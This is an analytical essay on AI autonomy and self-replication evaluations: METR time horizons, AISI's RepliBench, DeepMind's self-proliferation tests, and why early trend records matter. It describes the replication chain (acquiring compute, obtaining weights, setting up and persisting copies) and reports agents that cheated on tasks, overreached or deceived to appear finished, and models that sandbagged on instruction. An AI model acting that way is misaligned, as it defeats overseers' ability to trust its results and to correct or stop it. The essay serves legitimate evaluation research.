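# Why autonomy and self-replication evaluations need early longitudinal baselines

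## What the evaluations test and what a longitudinal baseline is

AI developers, governments and independent researchers run autonomy and self-replication evaluations on AI models. An autonomy evaluation measures how much work an AI system can complete without human help. A self-replication evaluation tests whether the system could copy itself onto other computers and keep running there. Testers mostly run both on frontier models, the most capable models at a given date. They can wait until a model looks as if it might be dangerous and then test it thoroughly, or they can run the same tests on successive models, starting years earlier, so that they have a record to compare later results with.

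A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to do anything else. This software, called a scaffold, passes the model's output to tools such as a command line or a web browser, feeds the results back to the model and repeats the loop until the task ends. A model connected to tools in this way is called an agent. An agent given a bug to fix can open the file, change the code, run the program and try again if it crashes, whereas a chatbot without tools can only give advice.

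Elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, can change an agent's score substantially. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a case in which staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one model (its standing instructions, command-line tool and handling of long jobs). The score on a set of cybersecurity tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, with no change to the underlying model. A low score can therefore result from too little elicitation as well as from a weak model. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, asks testers to at least match the elicitation that malicious users could manage.

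### What the tests ask, and why it matters

A typical autonomy task consists of written instructions, some starting files and a program that scores the result. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) gives examples from METR, a non-profit research group. One is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia, which takes a person about a minute. Another is to convert data from one format to another by working out the rules from examples, which takes about an hour. A third is to make a trading simulation run thirty times faster, which takes an expert a full day. Researchers can use many such results to calculate a model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

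Self-replication tests cover a narrower set of skills. AISI's RepliBench has separate tasks that simplify real steps such as passing a financial company's identity checks, buying computing power and copying a model onto a new machine. AISI warns that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate outside the test, or that it would try to.

Capability is what a model can do if it tries, while propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. Sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, illustrates the difference. AISI found that some models could sandbag when researchers told them to, which is a capability. It had not caught any of the models it tested up to late 2025 sandbagging without being told to, which is evidence about propensity.

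Both kinds of evaluation concern a risk researchers call loss of control, in which AI systems operate beyond human ability to correct or stop them. Definitions vary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Commission uses a broader definition, which covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares a range of definitions and finds no common one, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control by degrees, to systems far less capable than a superintelligence.

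For testing purposes these differences seem fairly small. An agent that can work alone for long stretches can carry a plan through many steps without anyone checking it. An agent that can copy itself weakens the off switch, because shutting down one copy does nothing about another on a rented server. Either ability makes a system harder to correct or stop, whichever definition one prefers. (Neither test bears on what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control erodes.)

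Bengio and colleagues list two conditions that the outcome requires besides capability: a propensity to use the capability harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the access to do so. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) makes the same division, using the terms means, motive and opportunity. METR examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally and concluded that they could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one highly robust. The evidence on motive was mixed. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to finish them, or to look as if they had. As of June 2026, though, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term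 power.

A record of autonomy and self-replication scores therefore tracks only one part of the risk. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) reports that two of the models it covers, Qwen3-14B and MiniMax-M2.5, had comparable overall scores for loss of control but markedly different mixtures of misaligned motive, harmful capability and evasion of monitoring.

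The evidence for loss of control and autonomous replication is still thin. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies on how well they measured what they set out to measure. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" and autonomous replication only "speculative", because the two studies on replication pointed in opposite directions. These labels describe the quality of the evidence, not the probability of either outcome, and they cover models only up to mid-2025. The researchers also advise regulators not to divert resources from risks with stronger evidence, which bears on a current dispute over whether testing for misuse by people should come first.

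No study they reviewed scored highly on whether its results would carry over to the real world, and they suspect that no responsible experiment could do so for the most dangerous abilities. Repeating an unrealistic test does not solve this problem, because the trend may show that models are improving without showing how far they are from being dangerous.

### One score and a series of scores

Suppose a model completes 40% of the tasks in a self-replication test, and the testers would start to worry at 80%. That score alone does not show how quickly models are approaching the threshold. If the previous model, released six months earlier, scored 38%, scores rising at the same rate would reach 80% in ten years. If it scored 5%, they would get there in about seven months. Real scores do not climb in straight lines, but the two situations call for different responses.

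A longitudinal baseline is a series of comparable results on successive models that testers can compare later results with. A one-off test evaluates a single model, with no comparable earlier results. A good one-off test can show whether a model is above or below a given threshold today, but it cannot provide a forecast. It therefore cannot provide warning time, which is the interval between a forecast that models will reach the threshold and the date on which one does.

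Scores are hard to compare across models when the scaffold changes. If AISI had tested last year's model with the old scaffold and this year's with the improved one, up to ten points of the apparent progress between models would have come from two weeks of work by the testers. Testers want the best scaffold they can build when they judge whether a model is dangerous, but comparing the model with its predecessor requires the same scaffold as last time. A careful record probably needs a score from each.

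Some of the tasks also have to be easy enough for weak models to pass, because a series of zero scores shows no trend. *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, an early attempt to define when self-replicating agents become a concern, asks for comments on whether its proposed tasks are pitched "neither too early nor too late". This is harder to get right for a test meant to last for years, because it has to measure both today's weak models and the strong ones that follow.

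Some organisations already test repeatedly. AISI has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023 and had tested more than thirty by the time of its trends report. METR designed its risk assessment to be repeated. It argues that, for risks from misaligned models, assessing a company periodically looks much more promising than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release. But repeated testing is not enough for a baseline, because a second METR assessment will show a trend only where it repeats measurements from the first.

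The word "baseline" has another meaning in this field. Kwa and colleagues use it for timed attempts by skilled professionals at most of the study's tasks, more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. These attempts measure human completion time, which is how long a skilled person takes on a task, and it doesn't change when a new model comes out. A longitudinal baseline is a record of how models change, so testers who have tested only one model don't have one, even if they have human completion times for every task.

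### The argument for starting early

The case for building such a record long before any model is dangerous rests on four premises:

1. Safeguards take time to prepare.
2. Nobody can know a rate of progress without earlier measurements.
3. Testers cannot make some of those earlier measurements afterwards.
4. Late measurements are harder to trust.

Developers and governments set capability thresholds, levels of capability at which they have said that stronger safeguards are needed. If those safeguards take a year to build, someone has to see the threshold coming a year ahead. That requires a rate of progress, which requires at least two readings taken at different times. If nobody can take the older reading later, someone has to take it at the time. The case for starting early depends on every one of these steps. The premise about trust is somewhat separate. It is a good reason not to rely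 on a single late test, but it would not be a reason to start early if testers could reconstruct old readings whenever they liked.

Bengio and colleagues write that managing loss of control "could require substantial advance preparation". At least one developer plans on a similar assumption. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company whose alert thresholds are meant to trigger before a model reaches a dangerous level, and which may test more often or move the thresholds if fast progress makes its "safety buffer" too small. This shows that the company expects to need time, but not how much. The premise that developers need advance warning would fail if they could respond within days, say by withholding a model or cutting off its internet access, because a thorough test just before release would then be enough. Advance warning would also matter little if the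 safeguards were worth building immediately whatever the forecast. Bengio and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they are, since policymakers who act too early can entrench measures that do not work.

Estimating a rate of change clearly requires earlier measurements, but whether these must measure autonomy and self-replication in particular is open to dispute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many different benchmarks, or standard tests, on one scale and suggests using the trend on that scale to forecast individual benchmarks that have few results. If general progress predicted self-replication well, a dedicated series of evaluations would add little to ordinary benchmarks. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* seems to provide evidence against such a close link, because its scores do not simply follow general capability. But those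 scores combine capability with motive and evasion, and the capability part may track general progress quite closely. A dedicated series would also be less useful if abilities arrived in sudden jumps, because the past rate of progress would then be a poor guide to the future, however long the record.

The claim that some measurements cannot wait looks the easiest to attack, because much of the best-known record of AI autonomy was reconstructed later. Kwa and colleagues published their method in 2025 and applied it to models going back to 2019, adding 66 very short tasks so that models from before 2023 would register on the scale. Testers who wait still risk losing access to a narrower set of things: models that developers have since deleted, internal models that outsiders could examine for only a few weeks, and the scaffolds people were using at the time. The European Commission makes a related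 point about incident records, noting that relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company learns that something has gone wrong, though this is only an analogy for test scores. The claim would fail if developers kept every important model and its tools in working order and let testers back in on request.

The worry about late measurements also has more direct support. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described METR's main set of software tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models succeed so often that the tasks barely separate them. Few of the tasks were very long, and the human completion times for those were often guesses. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant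 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were describing the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this as a structural problem that will undermine any fixed test.

Still, the problem arises because models outgrow the tests, not because measurements are late, so better tests could in principle fix it. If evaluators can write hard tasks faster than models learn to pass them, and can reliably catch cheating and sandbagging, a late measurement might even be more trustworthy than an early one, because later evaluators can learn from earlier mistakes.

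## Measuring task length across generations of models

An ordinary benchmark separates models only within a narrow range of ability, so it is a poor basis for a record lasting years. When the best models reach the top of the scale, researchers write a harder benchmark, and 60% on the new one has no fixed relation to 60% on the old. Kwa and colleagues point out that no existing benchmark could usefully compare GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, with o1, a reasoning model it released five years later.

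METR gets around this by first placing tasks on a scale according to how long they take people, so a three-second question and an eight-hour project can be compared directly. It then places each model on the same scale by its time horizon. The earliest models fall among tasks that take people seconds, and current ones among tasks that take hours or days. If models become able to complete the longest tasks, testers can add longer ones and keep the same unit.

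Comparing models by task length only works if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This mostly holds for METR's software tasks, where Kwa and colleagues found that human completion time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. Their explanation is that agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skill or knowledge any single step requires.

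### How METR calculates a time horizon

The work starts with a set of tasks. For the 2025 study, Kwa and colleagues combined 170 of them from three collections:

- 97 tasks, mostly from HCAST, a collection covering software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with human completion times from one minute to around 30 hours.
- Seven machine learning research tasks from RE-Bench, each of which takes an expert about eight hours.
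- The 66 very short tasks that METR added for the oldest models, each lasting between one and 30 seconds. One asks which of four files is a shell script.

METR finished writing the short tasks before seeing any AI attempts at them, so it could not have chosen them to produce a neat trend. When the scoring program gives partial credit, the researchers set a passing score.

The professionals who supply the human completion times work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that suits quantities varying by multiples. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a task typically has about four human attempts.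 They also report that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks in the set it adopted in 2026, and used an expert's estimate for those.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group publishes its results, describes how testers then evaluate the agents. They choose and adjust a scaffold on a small separate set of tasks to avoid tuning it to the real test. They run the agent six times on each task, with limits on time and on the amount of text it may process. Then they look for runs in which the agent cheated, check that the text limit was high enough, and rescore where necessary. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

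The last step turns about a thousand passes and failures into one number. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near-certain success on the shortest tasks to near-certain failure on the longest. It measures task length in doublings, so the step from one hour to two counts the same as the step from four hours to eight. Some tasks are close relatives, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and METR gives each member of a large family less weight so that a knack for crosswords doesn't distort the result. The formula for the curve is:

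P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here P is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time a human takes to complete the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and P is one half, which is why h is called the 50% time horizon.

For a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope b of 0.6, P is about 23% on a four-hour task. The task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the difference between the logarithms is −2. Multiplying by −0.6 gives 1.2, exp(1.2) is about 3.32, and P is 1/4.32. The same formula gives the model's 80% horizon. P is 0.8 when b times the difference in logarithms equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and 60 minutes halved 2.31 times is about 12 minutes.

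| Human completion time | 12 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 80% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% | 14% |

A slope of 0.6 is realistic because it makes the 80% horizon one fifth of the 50% horizon, roughly the ratio Kwa and colleagues found. With this slope, the success rate declines gently as tasks get longer. This model fails one 12-minute task in five but still completes about one eight-hour task in seven. Its 99% horizon would be about 18 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

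Even the 80% horizon deserves some caution, because it is not a separate measurement. It comes from a fitted curve that is determined by only two numbers, h and b. As METR (2026) notes, a model that gets better at tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the fitted curve flattens. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an outside analysis, argues that METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. If that is right, the 12 minutes in the example should be closer to one minute. The same analysis finds that the correction moves forecasts by no more than about a year, since it changes the level of the horizons but not their trend.

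### The record from 2025 to late 2026

The March 2025 study covered 13 frontier models released since 2019 and found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. To check whether the 66 very short tasks had shaped the result, Kwa and colleagues left them out and measured growth only from 2023 to 2025. The growth rate was within 11% of the rate for the full trend.

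In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the task set. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly to fix confusing instructions, scoring errors or openings for cheating. The new total was 228, and the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 models. (Several of the others were no longer available.) These are some of the results, with confidence intervals in brackets:

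| Model | Horizon on the 170 tasks | Horizon on the 228 tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) | +11% |

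The measured task lengths fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend line became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days on the new tasks, compared with 165 days on the old ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and therefore track a slightly different trend. The choice of tasks can thus change the measured doubling time by about a fifth, even when the models are largely the same.

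METR also switched to different software for running the agents, which could have affected the comparison. To isolate the software's effect, it ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR concluded that the software accounted for a fairly small share of the revisions.

The figures for later models are larger and much less certain. In March 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the 228 tasks. The next month METR (2026) found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored cheating. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the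 horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

METR needed longer tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues published results from an extended set on 20 November 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The reported doubling time for task length is about 3.6 months.

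At that pace the horizon grows tenfold in a year. The January doubling time of 131 days implies roughly sevenfold growth, and seven months implies a little over threefold. These rates cover different periods and different tasks, so comparing them doesn't establish a steady acceleration. The January data already gave a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, and 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is slower than that. The January analysis provides better evidence of acceleration, because its doubling time falls from 196 days since 2019 to 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024, though the 2019 figure uses old estimates for the earliest models. The November figure is consistent with continued fast growth and doesn't require a further acceleration.

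The update also included tasks that no program can score, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to grade, and the researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. METR had been moving toward such tasks for some months. METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release on five tasks, including a set of conceptual arguments and a contest in training a small language model quickly.

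Models improved on these tasks too. Those from a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar". This is somewhat at odds with the finding that no design was useful. It is also hard to turn into a trend, because a grade relative to a bar has no obvious conversion into hours. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects that trends on hard-to-verify work will remain difficult to establish. The gap probably exists because developers can train models by trial and error wherever a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but have a harder time where success is vague or takes months to confirm.

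### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model also cannot reach a long horizon by doing many short tasks in a row. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a fault that only someone who remembers the earlier faults can understand.

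The 50% is an average over tasks of a given length, some of which the model always completes, some it always fails and some it completes only sometimes. It is easily misread as an even chance on every task. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on the older tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole dataset. In 83% of the sets of runs by one model on one task, the runs all passed or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if repeated runs were independent. Rerunning an agent after a failure therefore often won't help, and its horizon indicates only a little about whether it can do a particular job.

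A model's time horizon does not measure the share of jobs it can do. METR's tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The human times also come from people new to the problem. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some repairs from METR's own code, the contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. An agent with an eight-hour horizon is therefore closer to a capable new hire on the first day than to an experienced colleague, who might finish the same work in half an hour to an hour and a half.

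### Whether minutes measure difficulty

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human completion time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this by reanalysing the 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that only had to keep rising. They fitted the curve on some families of tasks and used it to predict the results on others. Its predictions were better than those of a slightly improved version of METR's method on all 12 of their accuracy measures.

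The curve was close to straight over most of its length but almost flat between two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. A model whose horizon went from three minutes to 30 had therefore improved much less than one that went from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. This most affects models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, including the GPT-4 generation. For some of them, the corrected horizon falls outside METR's original 95% confidence interval.

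That is a real fault in one stretch of the record, but it damages the whole less than expected. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. METR's formula does not use release dates, so the fitting cannot have produced the trend. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's underlying ability without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, the points fell almost exactly where METR had put them. METR's chart may be a good chart of ability with somewhat inaccurate labels in hours.

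The warning about longer tasks seems more serious. The relationship is roughly straight up to about 30 hours, but it may not stay straight beyond that. If the curve is flat between one week and one month, a modest improvement could carry horizons quickly through that range. If it is steep, horizons could stall even as models keep improving. The November update extended the record to these longer tasks.

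*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more general objection, that no measure of AI capability has equal steps in the way that degrees Celsius do. Without equal steps, nobody can say whether going from five minutes to ten is as much progress as going from five hours to ten, or whether AI is "improving exponentially" in any deeper sense. This seems right, and it should make people more careful with the word "exponential". It matters less for forecasting when models will manage week-long tasks, because that forecast only requires the trend in task length to continue, even if the steps are unequal.

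### Errors in the human times

METR treats each human completion time as exact, although these times are uncertain. Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in the 2025 study succeeded, and METR ignored the failures when it calculated the times. If someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours, so leaving out such attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are.

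ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. Counting the failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about five to 28 hours. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

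If every estimate of how long a task takes humans is too short by the same factor, every model's time horizon is too short by that factor. On a logarithmic chart, this moves the whole line down without changing its slope. Only an error that differs between short and long tasks, or between old and new models, can change the measured doubling time.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for easy ones, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's. Another possible source of error is that METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more in its January set, and had guessed the rest.

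In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake it had made with regularization, a technique that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. METR (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are more than six doublings apart, so an error of this size at one end changes the slope between them by only around 5%.

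The change of tasks in January had a larger effect than any of these. ErnestScribbler's check varied the human times and how METR used them, so it does not test whether a different set of tasks would show a different trend. "Robust" is a fair description of the doubling time on METR's tasks, but most of METR's critics have focused on whether it holds for other work.

### The objection that the tasks are too tidy

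Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how the chart circulates online, often with the suggestion that models may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR's tasks are weak evidence for that prediction. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people, partly stated goals and results that no program can grade. Developers can also train models more easily on tasks like METR's, so progress on them may be faster than on other work.

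METR accepts much of this, and its main reply concerns the trend. Kwa and colleagues scored their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length but improved at similar rates on the messier and cleaner halves. The researchers also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of real software repairs, and found exponential growth with an even shorter doubling time. They suspect that its human time estimates were too low for the easier tasks, which would exaggerate the rate of growth. On repairs to METR's own code, agents did about as well as their horizons predicted when task length was measured by the contractors' times.

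METR has since reported similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, with very different absolute horizons. This supports METR's position, though the method doesn't transfer everywhere. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between how long video understanding tasks take humans and how well AI does on them, and that Mertens and colleagues found the same in 2026 across a broad range of economically relevant work. Where the link is weak, a time horizon means little, even if models are improving quickly.

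All these checks are also limited by how tidy their tasks are. Even the messier half of METR's tasks is fairly tidy, because a program has to be able to score it. Agents performed substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. Kwa and colleagues say their experiments could detect large differences in trend, but do not rule out meaningfully slower progress on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job.

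OpenAI found that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates the size of the gap using figures from OpenAI and Google. He calculates that, at 80% success, time horizons estimated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

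Those large ratios may be weak evidence about the trend. Naam's estimates are scores on a general index of AI capability converted into METR's hours, not METR measurements. They also use 80% horizons, which may be about ten times too long for the reasons given earlier. If the companies judged task length by how long their own experienced staff would need, the difference between newcomers and maintainers could account for another factor of five or more. Together these would explain a gap of this size even if models were improving equally fast on both kinds of work.

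A constant error cannot explain Naam's other claim, that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months of data from one company is little evidence compared with a record that goes back to 2019, and the comparison relies on extrapolated horizons at the long end, where METR's measurements are weakest. But if the gap keeps growing, METR's doubling time would describe progress on tasks that a computer can check, and models' ability to do messier work would be improving more slowly than the chart suggests.

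## Tracking the separate skills that self-replication requires

A time horizon averages over many unrelated tasks, so it gives only a rough idea of whether an agent could copy itself onto another computer and keep running there. Self-replication needs a particular set of skills, and an agent that lacks one of them may fail however good it is at the rest. RepliBench, the set of simplified tasks from AISI, covers four stages:

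- Obtaining money and computing power, so that the copy has somewhere to run.
- Obtaining the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone can download the weights of an "open-weight" model, but a closed model's weights sit on its developer's guarded servers.
- Setting up a working copy, which means transferring the weights, installing the software that runs them and connecting the result to a scaffold.
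- Keeping the copy running through crashes, restarts and attempts to remove it.

Some replicating agents would not need all four skills. An agent that broke into a suitable server would not need money, and one built on an open-weight model could get its own weights without stealing them.

### Why the whole chain lags behind its parts

Suppose that replication takes eight steps, and that an agent has the same chance of success at each one regardless of how the others went. Its chance of completing all eight is the chance for one step raised to the eighth power:

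| Success at each step | 50% | 70% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at all eight steps | 0.4% | 6% | 43% | 66% |
| At least one full success in ten attempts | 4% | 45% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

An agent whose success rate rises from 50% to 70% on each of eight steps has improved a lot, but it still completes the whole chain only 6% of the time, and a tester who makes ten attempts will more often than not see ten failures. If the rate on each step then rises to 90%, the overall rate reaches 43%. A test of the whole chain can therefore stay near zero for a long time and then appear to jump, even if the underlying skills improve steadily. Scoring each step separately would show that steady improvement.

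Multiplying the success rates of the steps is always correct if each step's rate comes from runs that completed the earlier steps. When testers measure each skill in a separate test from a clean start, as AISI does with RepliBench, multiplying the results assumes that the steps are independent. If they aren't, the product can be too high or too low.

Multiplying the success rates for each step underestimates the overall success rate if the same attempts tend to succeed at every step. For example, an agent that completes all eight steps in half its attempts and none in the other half has a 50% success rate at each step. Multiplying those rates gives 0.4%, but the agent's overall success rate is 50%. The estimate can also be too low because agents can retry a failed step or find a route that avoids it.

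Multiplying the success rates of the separate steps overestimates an agent's chance of completing the whole task if mistakes carry forward. An agent may do one step carelessly and pass that step's test, but ruin a later step. A long run can also involve more text than a model can process at once, which short separate tests would not reveal.

The example also hides bottlenecks, because it gives every step the same success rate. If seven steps succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds 5% of the time, the average is 87%, but the whole chain succeeds less than 5% of the time. If the next model raises the weak step to 99%, the chain's success rate rises to 92% in a single release. An average over skills can therefore be high while the whole capability is still out of reach, and it does not show how close that change is.

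A low overall success rate is not necessarily reassuring either. A population of copies grows if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone shuts it down. At a 20% success rate, that takes a little over five attempts per copy.

### The first tests, in 2023 and 2024

ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, tested a version of GPT-4 before OpenAI launched the model in March 2023. A follow-up study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023), gave 12 tasks to four agents, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. The researchers were interested in what they called autonomous replication and adaptation, a system's ability to make money, buy computing power, install itself on new machines and change its approach when a plan fails. They did not require the system to steal its own weights, because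 they wanted a threshold that would still be useful if the weights had already leaked.

The tasks ranged from finding a password in a set of files to setting up an open-source language model on a rented server. The agents completed the task in nine of 48 runs and partly completed it in three more. All four agents found the password. None completed any of eight other tasks, including creating a Bitcoin wallet. The agents often proposed sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, then got stuck in a loop or made up a result.

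The researchers had chosen tasks that they thought were easier than real replication, so these failures were good evidence that the agents were far from capable of it. The researchers were much less confident about the next generation, partly because the released GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than the pre-release version with almost the same scaffold. OpenAI had described the extra training as making the model more helpful and harmless, so training for some other purpose may have improved replication skills as a side effect.

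In its 12-task study, METR recommended finding tasks on which performance improves gradually, extrapolating from a larger set of them, and developing cheaper tests that people could run more often. This is close to asking for a longitudinal baseline. METR does not appear to have published a rerun of the 12 tasks on later models, so the study remains a detailed one-off test of early 2023 systems.

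Google DeepMind did repeat its tests. It uses the term "self-proliferation", and its task set has ten challenges that contain 45 smaller milestones. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on a family of open models, gives results for three models:

| Model | Challenges passed end to end | Challenges with every milestone passed | Milestones passed | Expert help needed, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 16 of 45 (36%) | 13,026 |
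| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 25 of 45 (56%) | 11,046 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 22 of 45 (49%) | 12,462 |

The end-to-end column is flat, but milestone scores clearly rose from Gemini 1.0 Ultra to 1.5 Pro. Gemma 2 27B is a smaller open model, so its lower score does not indicate a decline in frontier models. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed every milestone of two challenges without passing either from start to finish. This is a small example of the chain effect, presumably because a model tested on a single milestone is not affected by its own mistakes on earlier steps.

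The last column estimates how much information an expert would have to supply to get the model through all the tasks. Models improved more slowly on this measure than on the number of milestones passed. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed over 50% more milestones than its predecessor but needed only 15% less help, probably because the milestones it still failed were the ones that required the most help. The comparison covers less than a year of models, and the published series seems to end there.

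### The AI Security Institute's series

The longest public series appears to be AISI's. On 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The early model came out before AISI began testing, so AISI must have measured it some time after its release.

The rise is too large to be noise, since AISI normally runs each task ten times per model. Its implications for replication as a whole are less clear because the figures average over skills. The five best models in the third quarter of 2025 were strongest at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at setting up copies and keeping them running. Those later stages produce the lasting copy, so the success rate for a complete chain could have been far below 60%.

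AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete several steps in sequence without being noticed. Testing each skill separately doesn't measure whether a model can do this. AISI also had no evidence of any model spontaneously trying to replicate, so capability rose a great deal over these two and a half years with no visible change in models' propensity to replicate.

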